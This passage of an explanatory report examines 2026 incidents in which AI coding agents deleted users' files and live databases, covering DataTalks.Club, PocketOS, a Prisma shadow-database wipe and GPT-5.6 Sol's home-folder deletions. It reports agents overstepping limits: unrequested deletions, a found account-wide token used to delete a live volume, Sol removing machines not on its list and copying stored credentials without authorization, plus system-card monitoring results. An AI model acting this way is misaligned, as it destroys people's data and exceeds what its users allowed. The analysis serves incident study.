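The agent also chose a much more powerful command than its own description called for. It used `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder whether or not it is empty, on a supposedly empty folder. On a Mac, `rmdir` deletes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise reports an error, so it would have either done the job or shown that the folder still had something in it.

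According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, the photos were not in the Trash, iCloud had already copied the change to Apple's servers, and there was no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to an iCloud Drive feature that can restore deleted files, but only for 30 days. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database records that he later reported recovering the files this way. NDTV puts the loss at more than 15,000 photos, while Particle.news writes of tens of thousands of restored items, which may include other files.

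A separate report about Cowork also involves iCloud, but the mechanism is different. Wang and colleagues cite the report, issue 32637 in Claude Code's GitHub issue tracker, by its title. According to the title, Cowork "destroys user files" when it reorganizes documents that macOS has offloaded to iCloud, using `cp`, which copies files, and then `rm -rf` on "0-byte stubs".

These stubs are small placeholder files. A Mac can leave one in a folder and keep the document's contents in iCloud until someone opens the document. The hazard is older than AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Apple iCloud Drive bug permanently deletes files without warning* described how people who dragged such files out of their iCloud Drive folder could end up with only the placeholder, while the original disappeared.

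For example, a 40-megabyte file called thesis.pdf might be stored in iCloud, with only a zero-byte placeholder in the folder on the Mac. An agent copies the folder's placeholders into a new folder, which creates empty files with the same names, and then deletes the old folder. iCloud treats this as the user's decision to delete the documents and removes their contents from the cloud too, leaving only the empty files.

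Even a careful agent that compared each copy with its original before deleting anything would find that they match. Both files have the same name, size and checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that programs use to detect differences. The placeholder in the rebuild by Wang and colleagues also has the right checksum. Current agents still make this mistake in tests, as a later section describes. To catch it, the agent has to notice that a folder of documents takes up no space, or try to open one of them.

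### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The most recent case has the weakest documentation. On September 25, 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's source was a Reddit post that had since been deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives more technical detail, but it summarizes TechRadar and is not independent confirmation. The post may be accurate, but other developers can no longer question its author or ask to see the log.

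The developer had asked the agent to make a set of repairs to a program that analyzes historical stock-options data. Most went well, according to SC Media UK. One task was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions.

A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder and holds no files of its own. Programs that open it get the contents of the other folder. Junctions save copying large amounts of data into a test environment, but they also make the environment less separate than it looks, because it uses the files in the other folder.

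Suppose the folder `test\data` is a junction to `live\data`. Deleting the junction itself removes only the pointer. But a script that opens every folder under `test` and deletes the files inside will go through the junction and delete the files in `live\data`. Every path it prints begins with `test`, so even a person watching might see nothing wrong.

SC Media UK describes the second outcome, in which the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. It deleted files at a reported speed of about 470 a second, so a developer who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost thousands.

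The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the file history could not be recovered. Git normally stores this history inside the project folder, where a command that deletes too much can destroy it as well. Developers usually keep another copy on a service such as GitHub, and Reddit users criticized the author for not having one. The criticism is fair, although a remote copy would have reduced the loss without preventing the deletion.

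SC Media UK does not report the exact command, the agent's explanation, or the permission setting. The missing check was a search for junctions, which Windows marks in folder listings. The command `dir /AL /S` lists every link below a folder, including junctions. Running it on the test environment before deleting anything would have shown the agent which folders to unlink.

### Checking before an irreversible step

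The five cases have different technical causes, but in each the agent ran a destructive or hard-to-reverse command without checking the assumption that made it look safe. In Gupta's case, the agent assumed that a folder existed. In the others, it assumed that a path pointed to the intended target, that a directory was empty, that a copy contained the expected files, or that a test environment was separate from live files. The agents could have checked any of these assumptions with a read-only command.

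Coding agents check much of their work, but usually after a command has run, by reading its output. This works well for programming, where a failed attempt does little harm and the error message helps with the next one. It fails with `rm -rf`, because checking after the deletion can only show what is gone. Gemini CLI and Antigravity both diagnosed what had gone wrong after their users noticed the loss, though much of the information they needed had been available before the deletion.

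A commenter in the thread about Gupta described a smaller version of the problem with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. Copilot had garbled a file while editing it and wrote that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but its context no longer held enough of the original to do so. Writing the new version first, under another name, would have revealed this before anything was deleted.

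More checking would not prevent every loss of this kind, as the placeholders show. Delaying permanent deletion is more robust. An agent can rename an old folder or move it to the Trash, let the user look at the result, and delete the old files a day later. The files take up disk space until then, but none of the five users had asked for anything that required permanent deletion within seconds. The delay would also have protected against the mistake that nobody foresaw in the September case, because renaming a folder that contains junctions leaves the live files where they are.

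## How have agents mistaken a live system for one they could safely delete?

The junctions in the September case made live files look like part of a test environment. In three cases from 2026, agents made a similar mistake with cloud-hosted systems. In February, Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's course platform while cleaning up duplicates. In April, an agent in Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database while working on a test copy. In July, Claude Opus 5 emptied a website's live database with a command that normally only compares two versions of its structure.

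### DataTalks.Club and the swapped state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of February 26, he was using Claude Code to move a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which already hosted his course platform. About a week later, he told the story in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

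Grigorev managed his AWS systems with Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from text files. The files describe the servers, networks and databases that should exist, and Terraform creates whatever is missing. Terraform keeps a state file that links each item in the description to a real item in the cloud. The command `terraform plan` prints the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists.

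`terraform destroy` removes the resources listed in the state file in the working folder, whether they belong to a live system or a test copy. The folder held different state files at different points in Grigorev's session.

| State file in the working folder | What it lists | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| None, on the new laptop | Nothing | Nothing |
| The file from the interrupted setup | The new duplicates | The duplicates |
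| The file from the old computer | The live course platform | The live course platform |

Claude had advised him to keep AI Shipping Labs separate from the course platform. He overruled it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so he put both sites in one Terraform setup.

He had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record that any of his systems existed. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly, a company that sells incident-response software, he recalled that the agent reported a hundred resources to create when he expected five or six. It was already creating them, because he had turned off Claude Code's approval prompts. By the time he interrupted it, it had created some duplicates.

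Grigorev asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those. In the interview he said he had also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. He doesn't mention asking for a list in his post.

While the agent was deleting duplicates, Grigorev fetched an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then wrote that it could not finish the cleanup with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which "would be cleaner and simpler". That would have been true with the newer state file, but with the old one in place, the command deleted the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The database held two and a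 half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Whether Grigorev approved this is open to interpretation. He wrote in his post that he "didn't stop the agent", while in the interview he remembered thinking, "Let's nuke it." In both accounts he accepted a quicker way to delete the duplicates but did not agree to delete the platform. The agent apparently never pointed out that the state file had changed.

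By default, `terraform destroy` lists everything it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Here, the list would have included the production database. But Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, an option that makes Terraform go ahead without waiting.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to an error in setting up the new laptop, which left the automation unable to identify what was "real". That error explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because `terraform destroy` can't remove a system that is missing from the state file. The command could delete the platform only after the old state file, which recorded it correctly, arrived from the old computer in the middle of the cleanup.

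Grigorev stayed calm at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. He could see the latest one in the event log but couldn't open it. AWS support told him that the deletion request had covered the snapshots too. He had not known that deleting a managed database could also delete its automatic backups.

To get a quick answer, Grigorev moved to a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support found one snapshot on AWS's side that was not visible in his account. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and the main course-answers table again held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev wrote that without the snapshot, the data from older courses would have been permanently lost.

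### PocketOS and the token for domain names

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost its production database on Friday, April 24, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day, before he knew whether the data could be recovered. Most of what is known about the agent's actions comes from that post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

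The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It found that a password or key didn't match the one the system expected. According to Crane, the agent decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for a token, found one, and sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

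Deleting storage can fix some login problems. The standard container version of the database PostgreSQL, for example, sets its password only when it starts with an empty volume, so developers sometimes wipe a test volume to clear a password mismatch. The agent may have been attempting the same fix. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, wrote that it intended to delete the volume and recreate it, but Crane's post mentions only the deletion.

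The request consisted of the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb". It did not include the word "production" or "staging", so a person reading the command in an approval prompt would have seen that it deleted a volume, but not which one. Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to show such prompts.

### Where was the token, and what could it do?

Accounts differ on where the agent found the token. Crane wrote that it was in a file "completely unrelated" to the task. The Daily WTF wrote that the agent had scanned the code for a key, which would put the file inside the project. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes a token stored on the user's machine and later refers to a config file.

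These descriptions are compatible if the token was in a settings file in the project folder. But if it was elsewhere on the computer, the agent went outside the project to find it, and a sandbox that blocks reading outside the project would have prevented the deletion. Nobody has published the file's location.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the software. Crane wrote that nothing in Railway's setup process had warned him that the token could also delete volumes. He claimed that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights.

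Railway disputed part of this. According to Abdelwahab, an engineer there, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process did not make these options obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

Crane's claim was therefore too broad, but the narrower tokens might not have helped him much. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where tokens work, not which operations they permit. PocketOS's domains presumably belonged to the live environment, and a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. A token that could only change domains could not have deleted it, and Crane complained that customers had been asking for tokens limited by operation for years.

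### What was the agent trying to delete?

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only". It added that it had not checked whether the volume's ID was "shared across environments", and had not read Railway's documentation.

If that is accurate, the agent was trying to delete test data, but it is unclear how the live volume's identifier got into the request. Staging and production may have shared one volume, in which case no deletion could have been limited to staging, or they may have had separate volumes and the agent used the wrong identifier. In the post, Abdelwahab calls the target a production volume but doesn't describe the staging setup. Railway's records could show which explanation is right. The agent gave its own explanation after the loss, in response to an accusation, so it is weak evidence of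 what led to the request.

The confession became famous for the sentence "I violated every principle I was given". But the rule the agent quoted from its instructions forbids destructive *git* commands, such as overwriting a project's recorded history, unless the user asks for them. A request to a hosting provider isn't a git command, but the agent extended the rule to volumes, arguing that deleting one is far worse. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but Crane overstated the case when he wrote that the agent had listed the specific safety rules it broke.

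### How PocketOS got its data back

Crane believed that the backups were deleted along with the database, because Railway stored them in the same volume. He quoted a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

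His post therefore describes the damage as it looked after about 30 hours. On April 27 he wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another location for events such as a data center fire, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab said the request had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

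The deletion worked as Railway had documented it, although Crane quotes the company's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as first responding, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible". In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked about a volume deleted on April 13. A Railway employee answered that `volumeDelete` removes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The PocketOS recovery casts doubt on whether such deletions are permanent, because Railway evidently had copies in at least one case where its support staff would have called the data unrecoverable. It is unclear whether the other customer's data could also have been saved.

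Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Live Science was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic.

Some coverage got basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic", but Anysphere created Cursor, as Information Age reported. This matters for deciding who was responsible, because Anysphere wrote Cursor's standing instructions and safeguards, while Anthropic trained the model that chose the command. Mallett also described a 30-hour outage, but Crane's customers were working again by then, with three months of data missing.

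### Opus 5 and the shadow database

The third victim was a Reddit user whose personal website compared software tools. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reproduces the opening of the user's post and dates the loss to July 28. The user wrote that they tried Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and that it wiped the entire database "within 10 mins". They complained that weaker models had helped build the site and had never done this.

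*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), in Russian, gives the fullest description of what happened (Antipov, 2026). The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent was allowed to explore the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content.

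It did this with Prisma, a set of tools that connects programs to databases. Prisma records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. Replaying all the migrations in order on an empty database should produce the current structure. Older versions of Prisma replayed them in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database, to work out what structure the real one should have.

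The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure. A command with "diff" in its name would not normally change any data. But the agent had given the address of the live database in the option `--shadow-database-url`, and Prisma did to it what it does to any shadow database:

1. Prisma deleted everything in the database to get an empty starting point.
2. It replayed the project's migrations, which recreated tables without any records in them.
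3. It could not recreate the tables `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, because the project's migrations were out of date and didn't include them.

All 22 tables lost their contents. The site lost almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison setups, and its users, reviews and likes.

Madden (2026), who works for Prisma, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* why the shadow database's address is easy to get wrong. Prisma usually creates and removes the shadow database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that. On Supabase, for example, developers set the address by hand. Prisma then wipes whatever is at that address at the start of each run, without asking for confirmation. Its documentation warns against using the same address for the shadow and live databases. The agent may have entered the live address because it was the only one available, although no published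 log shows this.

A few minutes later, according to Antipov, the agent interrupted its progress reports to write that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that this was its own fault. Unlike the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, it reported the loss before anyone asked.

Backups saved only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources, but had to reconstruct the site and add its content again. Another report collected by the AI Incident Database dates the incident to early August, which can't be right because Antipov's article appeared on July 30.

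### Identifiers without labels, and rights without limits

The technical details have little in common, but the mistake is similar.

| Case | What the agent relied on | What it referred to | What let the agent delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The state file in the working folder | The live platform | Grigorev's AWS access, with approval prompts off |
| PocketOS | A volume identifier | The live database's storage | A token for the whole Railway account |
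| Opus 5 | A database address in the shadow option | The live database | Direct access to the live database |

People who run a live system know from experience which accounts or folders are important, but much of that knowledge is never written down where an agent will find it. An agent can't tell from an identifier such as "3d2c42fb" who depends on the data behind it. Names can also be misleading, as when a field meant for a disposable database contains the address of a live one.

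Settings files cause the same problem. Madden describes an agent that was asked to add one field to a database and ended up dropping 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, which commonly holds addresses and passwords, pointed to production, and neither the agent nor the tool checked for this. Replit had built a version of this hazard into its product with its shared database. The loss of Bruno Lemos's database (covered in the section on GPT-5.6) and the dispute over Amazon's agent Kiro (covered in the section on the reliability of reports) also concern live systems.

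An agent can't delete the wrong system if it lacks permission to. In each of these cases, the agent's permissions were far wider than the task required. Grigorev kept development and production in one Terraform state because he worked alone and saw no point in separating them. The PocketOS agent was given a task in staging but could reach a token for the entire account. The comparison site's developer needed changes to a few pages but gave the agent control of all the data.

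The backups failed because the credentials that let the agents delete the databases also covered Grigorev's snapshots and PocketOS's volume backups. Both victims recovered everything only because each victim's hosting provider had kept another copy that customers could neither see nor delete. Neither victim had known that this copy existed.

Grigorev now exports a copy every night to separate storage that Terraform does not manage, so another `terraform destroy` would not delete it. He still uses the same AWS account, however, so an agent with full rights to that account could presumably delete the copy with a different command. A copy in a second account that the agent has no credentials for would be safer, but he considers separate accounts too much work for one person.

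### Was the setup at fault, or should the agent have checked?

Grigorev blames himself for ignoring Claude's advice, turning off approval prompts, and mentioning the archive before making sure that the cleanup was finished. Tom's Hardware agreed, attributing the loss to improper supervision. Grigorev also thinks that blocking individual commands won't help, because a capable agent will find another way to do the same thing. He thinks an agent should have no way to reach production.

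Critics made the same argument against Crane. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. Crane's answer, quoted by Information Age, was "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is only half convincing, because an agent that can read a file can use any key in it. Leaving a token there amounts to giving access, whatever the owner intended. But Crane could hardly have weighed a risk he didn't know about, and Railway accepts that its process hid how powerful the token was. The criticism is strongest in the July case, where the developer knowingly connected an unfamiliar agent to the only live database.

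Yet a poor setup doesn't explain why an agent would delete a volume to fix a login problem. Crane had not asked for any deletion, and the agent could have stopped to report the mismatch or checked with Railway which environment the volume belonged to. Grigorev made a similar point while defending Claude. He said that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. The agent had done the unpacking, so it had information that Grigorev lacked when he let the command go ahead. Running `terraform state list` would have shown the live database in seconds.

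Madden rejects both views and blames the tools, writing that these "aren't really agent failures." He has a commercial reason to think so, since he uses the article to advertise a new version of Prisma without a shadow database. His argument fits the July case well, because a comparison command silently erased data. It partly fits PocketOS, because Railway's API immediately deleted data that its dashboard would have kept for two days. It doesn't fit DataTalks.Club, because the name `terraform destroy` indicates what the command does and Terraform's own confirmation step was available.

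The user's setup mostly determined how much damage a mistake could do, and users can change it without waiting for better models, so Grigorev's position is good advice. But he puts too little blame on the agent. In the two cases with company data, the agent took a destructive step based on an assumption it could have tested, and the user had less information about the target than the agent did.

Asking for permission would have helped only if Claude had named what it was going to delete. It told Grigorev that it was about to run `terraform destroy`, and he let it, because the message described only the method of deletion. If Claude had told him that the command would delete the DataTalks.Club database, he would almost certainly have stopped it.

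## Why did GPT-5.6 delete users' files in July 2026?

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. By July 15, three developers had reported that Sol, the most capable of them, had deleted their files or a live database. OpenAI traced most of the file deletions to a mistake with `$HOME`, which stands for the user's home folder. That mistake probably explains one of the three incidents and may explain another, but the database loss had a different cause. OpenAI had reported on release day that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to do things users had not asked for.

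### Shumer, Kudish and Lemos

Matt Shumer, who founded the AI company OthersideAI, posted on July 10 that Sol had "accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". He was using Codex in ultra mode, in which Sol works harder on a task and delegates parts of it to other models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). These models, called subagents, run their own commands and report back to the main agent.

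The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* reports that the loss happened during a cleanup task. A subagent that was reviewing work replaced `$HOME` with the wrong path and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. That was Shumer's home folder, so the command would not have deleted macOS or most applications. The published accounts don't quote his request, so the cleanup may have been his idea or the agent's.

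It is also unclear who stopped the deletion. According to the database, Shumer stopped it. But the agent claimed in a message that it had found and ended the process itself, according to 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* ("Danger! GPT-5.6 deletes files by itself, AI startup boss loses his whole Mac"), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In both accounts, many files were already gone by then.

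Shumer acknowledged that he had used full access mode (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). He warned others not to give the model full access on any device that mattered. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him and offered help. There is no report that he got the files back, and 鹭羽 writes that they could not be recovered.

Joey Kudish wrote on X that Sol finished his task correctly and then started a cleanup he hadn't asked for. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered from backups and said that Sol needed to be "toned down". Ticong doesn't give the original task or the permission setting. Codex's default sandbox would normally have blocked deletions outside the project folder, so Kudish had probably turned the sandbox off or approved the command.

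Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost a production database on July 13. He had asked Sol for seed data, a small set of sample records, to test his app on his own computer. Sol produced the data and then ran the project's test suite. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, a cleanup step then executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE` on the live database, hosted by the company Neon. The project's settings listed the live database's address as the address of the test database.

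`TRUNCATE` empties a table and keeps its structure. `CASCADE` extends the command to every table that refers to the first one, and to the tables that refer to those. In an online shop, for example, each order usually refers to a user and each payment to an order, so truncating the users table with `CASCADE` would empty all three tables.

Accounts differ on where the command came from. In a screenshot that Ticong quotes, Sol wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which suggests that the command was part of the test suite. Test suites often empty their tables so that the next run starts clean. If that happened here, a human programmer or an older model running the suite with those settings would also have cleared the database. 鹭羽 instead says that Sol started a series of cleanup operations on its own after the tests, in which case Sol would bear more of the responsibility.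 The project's test code would show which account is right, but it does not appear to be public.

Sol couldn't restore the data automatically. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier, so he presumably lost at most an hour of new records. According to the it-daily report *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files*, he too was using full access mode, and he complained that this had never happened to him "with any other model, ever". His experience is weak evidence that Sol is worse than other models, because the address in his settings would have been just as dangerous with any of them.

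### How `$HOME` can change between commands

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the file deletions in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on July 16. He said the deletions "most commonly" occurred when users ran Codex in full access mode, without the sandbox or auto review. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes auto review as a feature for detecting and blocking risky actions. In these sessions, the model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

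`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the shell keeps and passes to the programs it starts. On a Mac, its value for a user named Sam is `/Users/sam`. The shell replaces `$HOME` with this value before it runs a command, as it does with `~`.

A programmer who wants to test a program without touching the settings in Sam's home folder can point `HOME` to an empty temporary folder, run the test and then delete that folder. This common technique works if all the commands run in the same shell.

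But when a shell closes, any change it made to a variable is lost. Many agent programs run each command in a new shell, which starts with the variable's original value. The table shows an invented example in which an agent has already created the folder `/tmp/test-home`.

| Command | `$HOME` if one shell stays open | `$HOME` if every command gets a new shell |
|---|---|---|
| `export HOME=/tmp/test-home` | `/tmp/test-home` | `/tmp/test-home`, until this shell closes |
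| `npm test` | `/tmp/test-home` | `/Users/sam` |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/tmp/test-home`, which the command deletes | `/Users/sam`, which the command deletes |

The commands are identical in both columns, so if a model wrote them assuming that one shell stayed open, rereading them would not reveal the error. The double quotation marks don't prevent it either, because a shell still expands `$HOME` inside them, though it would not expand `~`.

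The same thing can happen within one line:

`HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test; rm -rf "$HOME"`

A setting written directly in front of a command applies only to that command. Here the test uses the temporary folder, but when the shell reaches `rm`, `$HOME` is Sam's real home folder again.

This error can also happen when an agent uses subagents. A main agent might redefine `HOME` in its own shell and then tell a subagent to delete the folder. Unless the program passes on the new value, the subagent's shell still has the old value. This would fit Shumer's loss, and perhaps Kudish's, since a path that depends on a missing setting could be described as wrong or incomplete. Alternatively, Kudish's subagent may have received a path with its last part missing.

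The command recorded in Shumer's case contains the full path `/Users/mattsdevbox`, not `$HOME`. The AI Incident Database may have printed the command as it looked after the shell replaced `$HOME` with the path. If the subagent wrote the full path itself, the error happened before the shell ran the command, when the model worked out which folder `$HOME` meant, and anyone reading the command could have seen that it targeted the home folder. Sottiaux's short explanation is consistent with both possibilities.

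An agent can avoid the problem by storing the temporary folder's path in a separate variable, such as `TEST_HOME`. If that setting is lost between commands, the variable is empty and `rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"` deletes nothing. `HOME` is a bad choice because it would revert to the user's home folder, and `rm -rf "$HOME"` would then delete the user's own files.

Some news reports confused the `$HOME` variable with the folder it points to. Techzine wrote that the model "clears the $HOME environment variable", which would not by itself delete any files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* wrongly described `$HOME` as a temporary directory variable.

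Full access determines how much damage follows when a model confuses two folders, but it doesn't cause the confusion. In the default sandbox, the same command might still have deleted the project's own files, because most projects are inside the home folder. If the sandbox blocked the other deletions, the user would see some error messages and have little reason to complain to OpenAI. The model may therefore make this mistake in sandboxed sessions too, even though nearly all the reports come from people with full access.

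OpenAI also said the deletions were extremely rare and should not happen even in full access mode, according to The Decoder. Sottiaux wrote of "a handful of reports", which is a count of complaints, not deletions. He didn't say how many sessions OpenAI had searched for similar commands.

### What had OpenAI measured before the release?

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI published a first version for GPT-5.6 in June, when only a limited group had access, and promised an update for the general release. The updated version, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is dated July 9, one day before Shumer's loss. It covers destructive actions in two evaluations.

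In one evaluation, models did coding tasks in a folder where the testers had placed changes and data belonging to the user. The avoidance score measures how well a model avoided overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and Sol 0.83, while the smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. A second score counts only attempts in which the model also completed the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44 on this measure.

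OpenAI describes Sol as matching GPT-5.5 on the combined score. Subtracting one score from the other gives a less favorable picture, assuming that both are shares of the same set of attempts:

| Result | GPT-5.5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Task done, user's data intact | 44% | 44% |
| Task not done, user's data intact | 44% | 39% |
| User's data overwritten | 12% | 17% |

Sol failed the task while leaving the user's data intact less often than GPT-5.5 did, but it overwrote data more often. One would expect this from a model that tries harder to finish the task, although the scores don't establish the reason.

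The difference may also be partly chance. The card does not give the number of attempts. A difference of 17 failures to 12 could easily be chance if each model made 100 attempts, but 170 to 120 in 1,000 attempts each would be hard to explain by chance alone.

OpenAI had also dropped the extra prompts that told its models to be careful about overwriting. It had evaluated and released earlier models with these prompts, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, with the aim of "improving autonomy". The card doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 with the cautionary prompts. If it did, the drop to 0.83 could come from the missing prompts, the model itself or both. Testing Sol with the old prompts would have separated the two effects.

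A week after the release, OpenAI said it was changing Codex's developer message, the standing instructions the model receives, so it was again using prompts to address the problem. Codex users were still on the July version of Sol on August 6, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a newer one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). (The section on what the developers changed covers the fixes and OpenAI's August post-mortem.)

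The test is a poor guide to how often outside users lose data. The testers chose situations that encouraged overwriting, so 17% is far higher than the rate to expect in ordinary work. The test also concerned changes and data in the task's own environment, so a model could get a perfect score and still delete a home folder because a variable had lost its value.

### Severity 3 and the simulated sessions

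The other evaluation used records of real work. OpenAI took coding sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.5 or an unfinished version of Sol, cut each one off partway through, and had both models continue from there. Rerunning the original commands could have changed real systems, so another model simulated their output. That model had access to a copy of the code from that time, the original session, and a collection of earlier commands with their results.

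A monitoring model then read the continuation, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts), and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior "that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI gives the example of deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval. Severity 4 requires a broader plan against the user's interests, which OpenAI had never seen from Sol.

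In simulated sessions, Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the model, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of the simulation. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

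OpenAI said the absolute rates were low, but a low rate can still mean that users lose data every day. If one session in 100,000 ended in a serious deletion and developers ran a million sessions a day, there would be ten serious deletions a day. These numbers are hypothetical, and OpenAI's results don't show the actual deletion rate, because severity 3 also includes actions such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading private data to an unapproved service.

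OpenAI warns that the results are a better measure of risk inside the company than of safety for outside users. Its staff often use the highest reasoning settings, and it suspects that Sol's persistence at these settings explains part of the increase. It also found a stronger effect when the model had standing instructions to keep going. Outside users with lower settings might therefore see fewer such actions. But they work on personal laptops and small live databases, where a mistake may be harder to undo, and a solo developer has no security team watching the agent.

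The evaluation may also have been poorly suited to catching the `$HOME` error. The monitor looked for misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning. If the model intends to remove a temporary folder, its reasoning looks harmless, and the damage happens when the shell inserts a different path. A careful monitor might still flag the command, but OpenAI gives no example of this kind.

In a related test, OpenAI found that Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, so a monitor that saw only the reasoning could identify destructive behavior more reliably. OpenAI notes that the behavior was more visible but not necessarily more common.

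### The three virtual machines

The card also includes a deletion during OpenAI's own work. A user had given Sol permission to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol looked for them in one namespace, a section of a system with its own set of names, and didn't find them. It then picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, ended the programs running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are separate working copies of a Git project.

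Sol stopped after the user objected. It later acknowledged that machine 6 might have held work not yet saved to the project's history. The summary was written by OpenAI's monitoring model and is not a log of the commands, and it doesn't state that Sol deleted the machines themselves. Still, this incident is better supported than most incidents reported by users, because OpenAI had access to the full records and chose to publish it as an example of Sol's misbehavior.

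This case differs from the mistakes at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, where the agents seem to have believed they were deleting something disposable. Sol had a list of names and could see that the machines it chose were not on it. It could have told the user that it couldn't find the three machines, which would have taken a few seconds of the user's time.

The card also summarizes an incident similar to the search for a token at PocketOS. When a job could not read its files in the cloud, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorized this.

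### Was it an "honest mistake"?

Sottiaux wrote that the model "makes an honest mistake" when it deletes the home folder. The system card, however, attributes Sol's misbehavior in coding work to "overeagerness to complete the task" and a tendency to assume that anything is allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it.

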